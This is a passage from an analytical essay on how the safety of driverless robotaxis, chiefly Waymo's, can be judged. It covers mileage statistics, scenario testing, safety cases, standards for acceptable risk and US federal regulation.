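Miles driven provide some evidence even about faults that have not appeared. Software with ten faults like this one would kill 60,000 people a year in general use, considerably more than human drivers do, but it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of driving 271 million miles without any of those faults causing a death. A clean record therefore puts an upper limit on the harm that all faults together are likely to cause, including faults nobody has thought of.

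This limit holds only if future driving resembles past driving. A fleet that moves from surface streets to freeways, or from Phoenix to a city with heavy snow, will meet situations absent from its record. The limit also weakens as m grows. Wholesale deployment would change both the driving conditions and m, since it would put the cars on far more kinds of road and many more of them near each rare event.

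### The heavy tail

Developers record surprising situations, even those that cause no harm, and repair the software after each one, so a fleet should get safer as it drives. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, has argued that this improvement may stall because the distribution of surprises has a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of them may come from a huge number of situations that are each extremely rare.

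Two imaginary fleets each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles. After 100 million miles, it has almost certainly met all ten, and its engineers have fixed them. The second faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. After 100 million miles, it has met about 100 of them. Even if its engineers have fixed each of those perfectly, its rate of surprises has dropped by only 1 per cent. Halving the rate would take about 7 billion miles, or 22 years at Waymo's current pace.

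During the first few million miles, the two fleets would look alike. They would meet the same number of surprises, and every repair would seem like progress. But the first fleet would soon start to meet the same kinds again, while nearly every surprise for the second would be new. A developer could measure this difference with the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics. It puts the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind at roughly the share of past surprises that were the only one of their kind. If 80 of a fleet's first 100 surprises were one-offs, the next has about an 80 per cent chance of being new. The estimate depends on what counts as a kind, since "lane closure" and "lane closure with a missing cone" could be one kind or two. Even so, publishing it would show far more about the remaining risk than publishing another total of miles.

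The best reply to the heavy-tail argument is that a car doesn't need a separate repair for every situation. A car that slows down for anything large in its lane can handle a mattress, a ladder or a fallen tree. Waymo similarly says that difficult events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, now happen to its fleet regularly, and that its crash rates would be much higher if the cars handled them badly. This is convincing for events common enough to affect the crash rate. General caution also fails in some of the cases that matter most here, because a misinterpreted objective can make a car treat the harmful action as the cautious one, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it.

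### Carrying evidence to the next release

Some of a fleet's record, but not all of it, should count as evidence for a new release. Most of the program stays the same between releases, and if the record were discarded each time, Waymo would need most of a year of clean driving to pass the 3/R test again. But a new release can also introduce faults that the earlier miles could not have revealed, as the August 2025 release did when it caused the school-bus problem.

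A Bayesian calculation starts with a degree of confidence in a claim and updates it as evidence comes in. Conservative Bayesian methods require assessors to state only one or two beliefs they can defend, and use the least favourable assumption for everything else.

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a fleet's death rate is no higher than some low value L, and has no further opinion. The least favourable possibility is that the rate is exactly L if this belief is right and only just above the human rate R if it is wrong, because a fleet only slightly worse than people is the hardest bad fleet to detect. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers is then at least:

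θe^(−Ln) ÷ [θe^(−Ln) + (1 − θ)e^(−Rn)]

If R is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and L is a tenth of that, an assessor who starts 90 per cent confident needs about 75 million miles without a death to reach 95 per cent. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs about 300 million, slightly more than under the 3/R rule, because the assumptions are pessimistic.

The same approach works for a software change. Suppose the old release's record and tests justify 97 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher than L, and an engineering review justifies 90 per cent confidence that the new release is no worse. The chance that at least one of these claims is wrong is at most 3 + 10 = 13 per cent, so the developer can be at least 87 per cent confident that the new release's death rate is no higher than L before it has driven a mile. Reaching 95 per cent then takes about 105 million miles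 without a death, or about four months of driving for Waymo's entire fleet. If the developer changes the software again in that time, it needs a new argument that the change did no harm.

The value of the old record therefore depends on the strength of the evidence that the new software is no worse. If the review justified 50 per cent confidence instead of 90, the new release would need about 310 million clean miles, more than it would need under the 3/R rule with no history. Developers have to get that evidence from tests and analysis before the software reaches the fleet, because the new release has not yet driven those miles.

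## Evidence gathered before release: simulation, scenario tests and safety cases

New driving software has no record on the road, so its developer has to judge it from tests. The argument's fifth premise is that nobody can assume these tests will find a dangerous objective. Waymo has published a good deal about how it tests its cars, so we can see what such tests catch and miss.

### Recorded, invented and staged traffic

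A scenario test puts the software into a defined traffic situation and compares what it does with a standard set beforehand. For example, a car approaching a stopped school bus at 25 mph must stop and wait until the bus's flashing lights go off.

Some scenarios come from recordings of road tests. When a safety driver takes over from the software, engineers can simulate what the car would have done by itself. In one example from *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign, and the simulated Waymo car braked from 44 to 31 mph. Recordings include odd events that engineers would not have invented. They can also expose a misinterpreted objective, for example when the safety driver waits behind a bus but the simulated car drives on. However, they contain only situations the test cars have already met.

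Engineers can also invent scenarios in which two parts of an objective conflict. In the toy version of Waymo's school-bus fault, the car drives off once its software puts the probability that it is blocking a priority vehicle above one in three. A tester could put a fire engine behind the car, raise the probability in small steps and find the fault quickly. Replaying old recordings would not have revealed it, because the old prediction software put the probability at only one in ten. Invented scenarios are probably the best way to find a misinterpreted objective, but they would reveal this fault only if a tester thought to combine the bus with the fire engine.

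Closed-course tests use a real car, with dummies in place of pedestrians. They are too slow to cover many situations, but they show whether the simulator is accurate. If the simulated car stops a metre short of a dummy and the real car hits it, engineers can't trust the simulator's other results for hard braking.

### What 13,000 scenarios left out

Before Waymo started driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran its software through more than 13,000 simulated conflicts. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe some of them in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, including a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck and a scooter rider swerving out of a crosswalk. About half of the scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo repeated roughly 70 scenarios on a test track, using soft dummies, and required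 the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track did. This is a sensible check, but it works only for things a car can safely hit, so it provides little evidence about high-speed collisions with other vehicles.

Nobody can test every combination of conditions. Ten features of a scene with five possible values each give almost 10 million combinations, so Waymo's engineers chose representative ones for their scenario library. To check their choices, they reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a safety driver had taken over. The library had not covered 106 of these, or about a quarter. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle pulled out of a driveway or parking space in a way the library did not include. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but its engineers would have to review new events to find out how complete the library had become.

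The scoring is a greater limitation. These tests count collisions and serious injuries, and they include only conflicts that another road user starts. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone would score as well as one that waits. The tests also leave out later collisions that the robotaxi's evasive manoeuvre might cause between other vehicles.

Waymo tests compliance with traffic rules separately, but those tests have the same basic weakness, because they check only what their writers thought to require. If the writers required the car to stop for a school bus but forgot to require it to stay stopped, a car that stopped and then drove off would pass. Waymo's cars stopped and then drove off in this way in autumn 2025, although the company has not published the tests that the faulty release had passed.

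Even a reasonable score can move in the wrong direction. Kusano and colleagues found that a new release had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the previous one. The older software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrians, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo decided that the new behaviour was more cautious and did no further testing, since the release still met the standard. That decision seems reasonable, but it relied on people interpreting the score, and people can also persuade themselves to accept a car that has got worse.

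*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) separates fixed requirements, where a failure is enough to reject the system, from tests judged by how likely and severe failures are. A fixed requirement works for staying behind a stopped school bus, but not for deciding how hard to brake for something that might be a plastic bag, because both braking and not braking carry some risk.

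### Driving fatal crashes again

Engineers can also test software in simulations of real fatal crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started with the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded some, such as those in places that Waymo's cars did not serve, which left 72. They reconstructed how each vehicle moved, then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software.

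| Driver replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

The perfect result in the first row is weaker evidence of skill than the result in the second. Many fatal crashes start with someone who is drunk, speeding or running a red light, and software that obeys the law will avoid most of them. Both results also depend on reconstructions from limited crash records. Because those records contain the mistakes human drivers make, they are unlikely to include a case like the Cruise car that pulled over with a woman underneath it.

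A follow-up study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), compared Waymo's software with a computer model of a good driver. Waymo calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents someone who is sober and looking at the danger when it appears, with response times fitted to data on real drivers. The comparison covered crashes in which the driver had to respond to somebody else's mistake, except those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Waymo's software prevented 75 per cent of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent and 84 per cent for NIEON. The collision percentages would fit a set of 16 crashes, in which case the software prevented only two more than the model did.

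NIEON is a demanding standard in some ways. Unlike real drivers, the model never looks away, and Waymo gives it the best result from braking, swerving left or swerving right, while a person would have to choose one. But the model starts with the speed and position that the tested car had when the conflict began. The comparison therefore measures how well the software gets out of a conflict, but not whether a careful driver would have got into it.

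### The Santa Monica collision

That limitation became important on January 23, 2026, when an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned onto 24th Street at about 8:30 a.m. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. She had minor injuries.

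Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

An outsider can check only part of this. Waymo has published the model, but applying it requires knowing exactly when the girl came into view. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the model require expert judgement in some scenarios. Waymo also adjusts the model's response time to make its tests stricter or easier, and its statement does not give the setting that produced 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that the figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. Federal investigators had video from the car and the school, but their preliminary account gives no impact speed.

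Waymo's figure of 14 mph is plausible, but a small change in the assumed human response time would change it noticeably. As a rough check, if both the car and the modelled human brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.2 metres. The human therefore starts braking 2 metres later, or about a quarter of a second at that speed. If the human responded a tenth of a second faster, the impact speed would fall from 14 mph to about 12, and if the human responded a tenth of a second slower, it would rise to about 16.

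The approach speed matters even more. The limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. If a human driver first saw the girl at the same distance as in the 14-mph case and took one second to respond, they would hit her at about 8 mph if they were driving at 15 mph, and stop in time if they were driving at 12 mph. At 25 mph, they would hit her before starting to brake. The Waymo car may therefore have done much better than a typical driver but worse than a parent who knew the school and drove very slowly.

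NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution close to a school during drop-off hours, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The attentive-driver model cannot be used to test this, because it copies the car's speed. If the software recognised the scene but its objective did not favour slowing down, the objective was at fault, however quickly the car braked. The agency also asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had driven through a school zone, which would help put one collision in context.

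### How a safety case works

No single test can show that a release is safe, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "the car stops in time for pedestrians in crosswalks". Developers break this claim into smaller ones: the car detects pedestrians early enough, predicts that they will cross, and brakes hard enough. They then support each one with test results or analyses.

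A useful safety case also records doubts that could undermine its argument, which engineers call defeaters. For example, if all the detection tests used adults, they might not show that the car detects children. The developer can run more tests, keep the car away from schools or explain why the doubt does not matter. Reviewers can challenge specific steps in a written argument, which they cannot do with test reports alone.

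UL 4600 is a standard for building safety cases, first published in 2020 by the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories and now in its third edition. ISO 21448 concentrates on hazards from a system that works as designed, while UL 4600 covers the whole safety argument for running a vehicle without a human driver, including maintenance, software updates and the behaviour of people around it. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it has not. It also requires an independent assessment and continued monitoring after release. The standard does not prescribe sensors or software. It also sets no maximum crash rate, so a developer could follow it carefully and still choose a level of risk that the public would reject.

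### Waymo's criteria for a release

Waymo described its approach in *Building a credible case for safety* (2023), by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues. The paper defines a safety case as a formal explanation of how a company decides that its system is safe enough to drive without a human. Waymo divides hazards into those from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), engineers following this approach build safety in during development, predict the system's safety before release, and gain confidence from its performance afterwards.

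*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a release. The criteria cover system hazards, cybersecurity, requirements, collision avoidance, predicted crash rates, blocked traffic, traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, severe crashes, software bugs, unresolved risks and problems in the field.

Two of these criteria can conflict in the way that caused the school-bus fault. Under the criterion on blocked traffic, the car should avoid delaying other vehicles, but under the one on traffic rules, it must stay behind the bus. With a release that meets both targets on average, the car could still do the wrong thing when they conflict. Waymo does not rank the criteria. A single poor result does not automatically stop a release, although Favarò and colleagues report that single events have done so. This flexibility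 lets experts weigh all the evidence together, but it makes their decision hard for outsiders to predict or check.

The people responsible for each test method report to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. Waymo sets targets before each evaluation, and the board approves both the targets and the release. It can limit the release to certain conditions, cap the fleet's total mileage, divide that mileage between cities, or have the software installed on a few cars at a time.

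### A safety case for a stopped school bus

A developer needs several kinds of evidence to support even a narrow claim, such as "the car stays stopped for a school bus with active signals".

| Step in the argument | Evidence needed | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The written requirement matches the law | Legal review for each state | States differ on divided roads |
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | Recordings in rain and darkness and from side streets | Another vehicle hides the stop arm |
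| No other aim outranks waiting | Simulations with a fire engine or city bus behind the car | Nobody tests the right combination |
| Remote staff cannot wrongly send the car on | Deliberately wrong answers in simulation | The car asks a question that nobody tested |
| The car waits until the signals stop | Stops lasting several minutes | The software decides that the bus has parked |
| Later releases keep the behaviour | The same tests on every release | New prediction software upsets an old rule |

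Waymo's 2025 fault was in the third step, and the January 2026 violation in Austin was in the fourth. A reviewer of the first repair who had seen the argument laid out this way might well have asked about remote staff before January.

The numbers are also harder to meet than they look. By the 3/R rule, if the car recognised the bus in all of 3,000 varied encounters, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate at this step is below one in 1,000. But if each of the six steps failed once in 1,000 times, the car could pass as many as six stopped buses in every 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that met 500 stopped buses a day (an invented figure) would pass three of them.

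Limiting the fleet to one violation in a 180-day school year would require a failure rate of one in 90,000 encounters. Showing this from encounters alone would take 270,000 without a violation, or three school years. The developer therefore has to rely partly on design. It could add a separate check that prevents the car from moving while a stop arm is visible. If the planner and the check each failed independently once in 1,000 times, they would fail together once in a million. But if they used the same camera data, both would miss a hidden stop arm. The developer would have to address this possibility in the safety case before claiming the one-in-a-million figure.

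### When developers judge their own work

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. One example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its operators had a safety case, which was supposed to uncover dangers, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that it had missed a serious one. The review also found that people had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, which undermined the safety case.

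Waymo tries to counter this bias by separating the team that writes the safety case from the people who developed and run the test methods, according to Favarò and colleagues. The people responsible for the methods check that the safety case describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer then looks for bias. This is better than having engineers approve their own tests, but everyone involved still works for Waymo.

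Much of the evidence is also confidential. The 2025 criteria show that Waymo compares its predicted crash rate with that of human drivers, but not how much lower the predicted rate has to be. Favarò and colleagues leave out all numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for releasing a system. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that United Nations and European rules use human driving as a baseline but leave unclear how developers should handle concerns that crash statistics don't capture.

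Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Their software is valuable, and publishing test scenarios would encourage companies to train for them. An independent auditor could avoid both problems by examining the evidence privately and running its own scenarios that the developer has not seen. If the software failed many of these after passing nearly all the developer's tests, the developer's set of scenarios would be too narrow.

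The audits that companies have announced are usually more limited. In 2025 Waymo reportedly had TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audit its remote assistance operation and its programme for training police and fire crews. An audit like this can confirm that a company has sound procedures and trains its staff to follow them, but it doesn't assess whether the driving software has the right priorities or whether the targets for a release are strict enough. It also can't rule out individual mistakes in the area it covers, such as the remote worker's wrong answer in Austin. Gatik, which makes driverless delivery trucks, has gone further in one respect by publishing a framework for assessing its safety case.

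### Indicators that reopen the argument

A safety case can also become wrong after a good review, because software, roads and human behaviour change. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. If a measurement crosses its limit, the developer has to reconsider the claim. The limit for the fourth step of the school-bus case might be one wrong answer in 10,000 questions to remote staff. A single confirmed violation should be enough to make the developer reconsider the main claim.

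Waymo already monitors its fleet. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes comparing on-road performance with the measurements used to approve a release. But 38 days passed between the first school-bus violation it linked to the 2025 fault, in September, and its decision to send out a special update. An indicator with a limit of one violation would have triggered a formal review as soon as Waymo confirmed the first case. The review might not have produced a repair any sooner, but Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses while engineers looked for the cause.

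Indicators work only for things the developer measures. A count of collisions would not have crossed any limit in September, because the cars had not hit anyone. Outside complaints matter because they can reveal what the developer misses. The Austin school district's cameras and citations provided evidence of violations that Waymo may not have found itself.

### Releasing software in stages

Staged release reduces the damage when testing has missed a problem. A developer can install new software on a few cars, watch them and expand only if they behave as predicted. It can also start with easier roads or a smaller area. For example, according to a Waymo filing, California's DMV approved a larger operating area for the company's driverless service on November 21, 2025. About a year later, the agency barred the cars from the state's freeways, which shows that a regulator can also reverse a stage.

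A small first stage can find common faults but will often miss rare ones. Suppose a new release contains a fault that would appear twice a week across the whole fleet. If the developer installs the release on 5 per cent of the cars for one week, the chance of seeing the fault is only about 10 per cent. Installing it on half the cars for two weeks raises the chance to 86 per cent, but by then the fault will probably have appeared on public roads about twice. Waiting longer at each stage makes detection more likely but delays the repairs in the new release.

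A limited early release also has to expose the cars to the situation that triggers the fault. Some of Waymo's cars had probably been running the faulty August 2025 release for several weeks before most of the fleet received it, but the first violation Waymo linked to it came after the wider release. A trial during the summer holidays would have been even less likely to reveal the fault, because the cars would have met hardly any school buses.

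## How safe is safe enough, and what the law asks for

A developer could gather all of this evidence and still not know whether to release its cars, because test results can't determine how much risk is acceptable. The argument for requiring proof before wholesale deployment is incomplete for a similar reason. Even if driverless cars share dangerous faults that ordinary testing misses, whether to wait for proof depends on what "safe enough" means and how many people would die on the roads in the meantime.

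### Four standards

The simplest standard, which engineers call a positive risk balance, is that driverless cars should cause fewer deaths than human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) argues for allowing the cars on the road once they are safer than the average driver, because waiting for perfection leaves the driving to humans, who are far from perfect. This standard counts every life equally, but the result depends on what the cars are compared with. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against relying on a national death rate alone, which ignores where the cars drive and whether they put pedestrians at more risk. The average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Goodall (2021) describes a car that crashes at the average rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober".

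A stricter standard is that the car should drive as well as a careful and competent person. British courts already hold human drivers to this standard, and driving below it is an offence. The standard leaves drunk drivers out of the comparison, and it can apply to a single manoeuvre. For example, we know without 300 million miles of data that a careful driver stays behind a stopped school bus. The standard is harder to apply to a crash such as the Santa Monica collision, where someone has to estimate how quickly a careful driver would have reacted. It may also be too low for a car that can see in every direction at once. A careful human would probably have hit the woman whom the Nissan threw in front of the Cruise car, but a car with better software might have stopped in time.

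American regulators and the ISO standards use a third test, the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that NHTSA, apart from checking compliance with its equipment standards, looks for a specific behaviour or design fault that it can connect to a pattern of harm. It has not traditionally weighed that fault against the vehicle's overall record, so a good record does not protect a company from a recall. The test's weakness is that passing it guarantees little. On Koopman's reading in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), a car passes if it is not dangerous enough to recall, which he compares to choosing food because it isn't poisonous, even though that doesn't make it edible.

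In a companion paper, Koopman, the engineer who made the heavy-tail argument, and William Widen, a law professor, keep the positive risk balance as one condition among several. They say a car must also not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people, and must satisfy industry standards, regulations and ethical concerns. They ask readers to imagine that driverless cars halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. With round numbers close to the American ones, total deaths would fall from 40,000 to 20,000 while pedestrian deaths rose from 7,000 to 14,000, so nearly all the benefit would go to people inside vehicles.

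Koopman and Widen acknowledge that conditions like these can lead to more deaths. They consider a car that rolls through stop signs at empty junctions, and suppose that a study finds this prevents enough rear-end crashes to make the roads safer overall. They think people would still see the car as an unreasonable risk because it automates breaking the law. Anyone who counts only lives will find that judgment hard to accept. The best reason to accept it is that otherwise the company would decide which laws its cars need to obey, using studies it had probably paid for.

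### The cost of waiting

Human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year in the United States, so delaying the release of safer driverless cars also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, makes the best-known case for early release. It compares releasing driverless cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

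Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, present a model that calculates deaths for each year with and without driverless cars. The user supplies assumptions about how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how quickly driverless cars will spread, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether engineers can upgrade cars already on the road. Kalra and Groves stress that the model does not predict any of these inputs.

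RAND modeled 500 possible futures for self-driving cars. In most of them, releasing the cars early saved more lives in the short term than waiting, and in none did waiting reduce deaths in the long term. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017) describes two of these futures in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
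| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, while she did this research. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

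The cars become nearly perfect only five years apart in these two futures, so most of the difference of 520,000 lives must come from people starting to use them 20 years earlier. A rough calculation that assumes steady adoption suggests that less than a tenth of the lives saved by early release are saved before 2035, while the cars are still imperfect. The case for releasing mediocre cars therefore depends mostly on the lives saved later, once the cars are good.

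A simpler example shows why even a short delay can be expensive. Suppose driverless cars are 80 per cent safer than people from the start and take over another 2 per cent of all driving each year, up to 80 per cent. At today's death toll, they save about 590 lives in the first year and 23,000 in the fortieth. If the whole process starts a year late, it is always a year behind, so by the fortieth year the delay has cost about 23,000 lives, not 590. (This assumes that later cars spread no faster. Kalra and Groves assumed that they would, which makes delay cheaper.)

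All this is a strong argument against demanding near perfection, but not against demanding evidence. A regulator could accept cars that are only 10 per cent safer and still ask for proof of the 10 per cent. By the formula in *Driving to Safety*, that proof would take about 50 billion miles, or roughly 160 years of driving for Waymo's present fleet. Kalra's two reports are therefore hard to combine, because the smaller the improvement a regulator requires, the harder it is to show that a car has achieved it.

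In 2017, Kalra and Groves thought that waiting could be harmless only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which they judged implausible. Waymo has since come close to such improvement on city streets, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes from a fleet that drives about one in every 10,000 American miles. That figure excludes freeways and is weak evidence about deaths. But if Waymo has 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and each drives as much as its present ones, they will cover about 1.5 billion miles a year. That is enough to compare deaths with the human rate while the fleet still drives only about one in every 2,000 American miles. A company in this position could gather much of the evidence before it was able to build cars in very large numbers, so asking for it might cause little delay. A company with a small fleet and no published mileage would have to wait much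 longer.

### When every car has the same fault

Kalra and Groves's model describes a car's safety with a single rate that changes over time. The user enters the rate, so the model cannot show what happens if the developer has misjudged it.

Suppose a car is 10 per cent safer than human drivers in every situation its developer knows about. Human drivers kill about 5.5 people in 500 million miles, so this car kills about 5. If it also has one undiscovered fault that kills someone once in 500 million miles, the total rises to about 6, and the car is more dangerous than human drivers. A car that is 80 per cent safer kills about 1.1 people over the same distance, and could have four such faults and still be safer than human drivers. The risk of a fleet-wide error is therefore a serious objection to releasing cars that are barely safer than people, but a much weaker one if the cars are far safer.

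Supporters of early release might reply that a large fleet would reveal the fault quickly. If the same software drove every American mile, this fault would kill about 18 people a day, too many to overlook for long. If finding and repairing it took a month, about 540 people would die. That is a terrible number, but much smaller than the roughly 29,000 lives a year that cars 80 per cent safer than human drivers would save at that scale.

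This reply works for faults that cause one crash at a time. It fails when a single event affects many cars at once, because the harm is done before engineers can send out a repair. Koopman and Widen describe Cruise cars stranded together in San Francisco after a concert overloaded the phone network, on a street that had nothing to do with the concert. They ask what would happen after an earthquake. A few hundred stopped cars would cause a traffic jam. Hundreds of thousands could keep ambulances and fire engines from reaching people across a whole city, and averages from normal weeks don't measure that risk.

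### If early harm delays adoption

The model's results also depend on people continuing to adopt the cars after something goes wrong. Kalra accepted that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the cars should probably be released when their safety was between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

In the example with steady adoption, starting a year early saves about 23,000 lives over 40 years, and each year of delay caused by a backlash loses about as many. An early start with a one-in-five chance of causing a five-year delay therefore saves no additional lives on average.

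Nobody knows how likely a crash is to turn the public against the whole industry. After the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, Uber and Cruise eventually gave up their robotaxi businesses, but Waymo kept growing, so the damage fell mainly on the companies responsible. But public trust is low enough that a wider reaction is possible. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 13 per cent of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them and 61 per cent said they would be afraid. Good safety statistics may not help much. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, expects people to respond to each dramatic crash by asking whether a human driver would have done better, as most would have in Cruise's case, where the car drove off with a woman under it.

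### One fleet, judged four ways

A hypothetical fleet drives 300 million miles a year, about as much as Waymo's, with 80 per cent fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers would cause. Its cars also illegally pass stopped school buses about 20 times a year. They have not hit a child, and the developer has released one fix, which did not stop the violations.

The fleet easily passes the first standard. Human drivers would kill about 3.3 people over that distance, and the fleet kills about 0.7. If the fleet also killed two children a year at school buses, it would still cause 19 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. Many supporters of this standard would want the fault repaired, but the standard does not require it.

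The fleet falls short of the standard of a careful and competent driver around school buses, but probably meets it almost everywhere else. Whether it passes overall depends on whether good driving elsewhere can make up for that failure. It can't for human drivers, because a court may reduce the penalty for someone with a clean record but still finds that they committed the offence.

The fleet probably also fails the test of unreasonable risk, even though nobody has been hurt. Waymo recalled its cars over the same behaviour without a reported collision. But a recall usually leaves cars in service during the repair, so the fleet would stay on the road.

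Koopman and Widen's conditions most clearly rule out driving past a stopped school bus, because doing so breaks the law and puts the risk on children on foot. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats it as a real safety incident even if no one is hurt.

A fleet that fails this standard need not be taken off the road entirely. Grounding Waymo's fleet for a month would lead to about 75 more injury crashes if people made the same trips in ordinary cars and crashed at the human rate for Waymo's cities. Keeping the cars away from school buses while children get on and off, as the Austin school district asked Waymo to do, would remove the danger and lead to only a small fraction of those extra crashes. When a regulator can restrict one kind of driving instead of the whole fleet, there is often much less conflict between saving lives overall and protecting particular people.

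### The United States: certify first, investigate later

No federal agency approves a new car before it goes on sale in the United States. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. None of these standards covers how software drives. Waymo adds its system to ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals, so it has needed no federal permission to put thousands of them on the road.

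Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports have made much of the independent research on crash rates possible, but the rule does not require a report when a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything.

Companies that leave out the steering wheel may also need an exemption from federal standards that assume a human driver. On July 29, 2026, NHTSA gave Amazon's Zoox the first American approval for paid rides in robotaxis without human controls, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). Zoox had asked to be exempt from eight such standards, ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's Zoox wins limited federal approval for its autonomous vehicle* reports. The company may put up to 2,500 vehicles into service in each of the next two years, but may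 not sell them to the public.

The evidence behind this approval was mostly about the vehicle's equipment rather than its driving. NHTSA found the vehicle at least as safe as one that met the standards it had waived. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *No driver, not even a steering wheel*. As a condition of the exemption, the agency therefore requires Zoox to report inappropriate stops as well as crashes, publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if serious problems appear.

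Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, meets every applicable standard. It told NHTSA so when it began carrying paying passengers in the car in Austin on September 3, 2026, and the agency opened an audit the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA wants the technical data behind the certification and wants to know how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car. According to Bode's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026), Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thought the audit probably showed that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". The agency appears not to have announced a result by the start of December.

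Even if Tesla loses this dispute, the audit will reveal little about whether the Cybercab drives safely. American law currently limits a robotaxi fleet based on whether its cars have steering wheels rather than how well they drive. NHTSA may soon remove that distinction. Its head said it would "absolutely" consider dropping the steering-wheel requirement for driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is also working on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road. Morrison expects the first federal standards for automated driving systems before President Trump leaves office.

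### Safety cases in Congress

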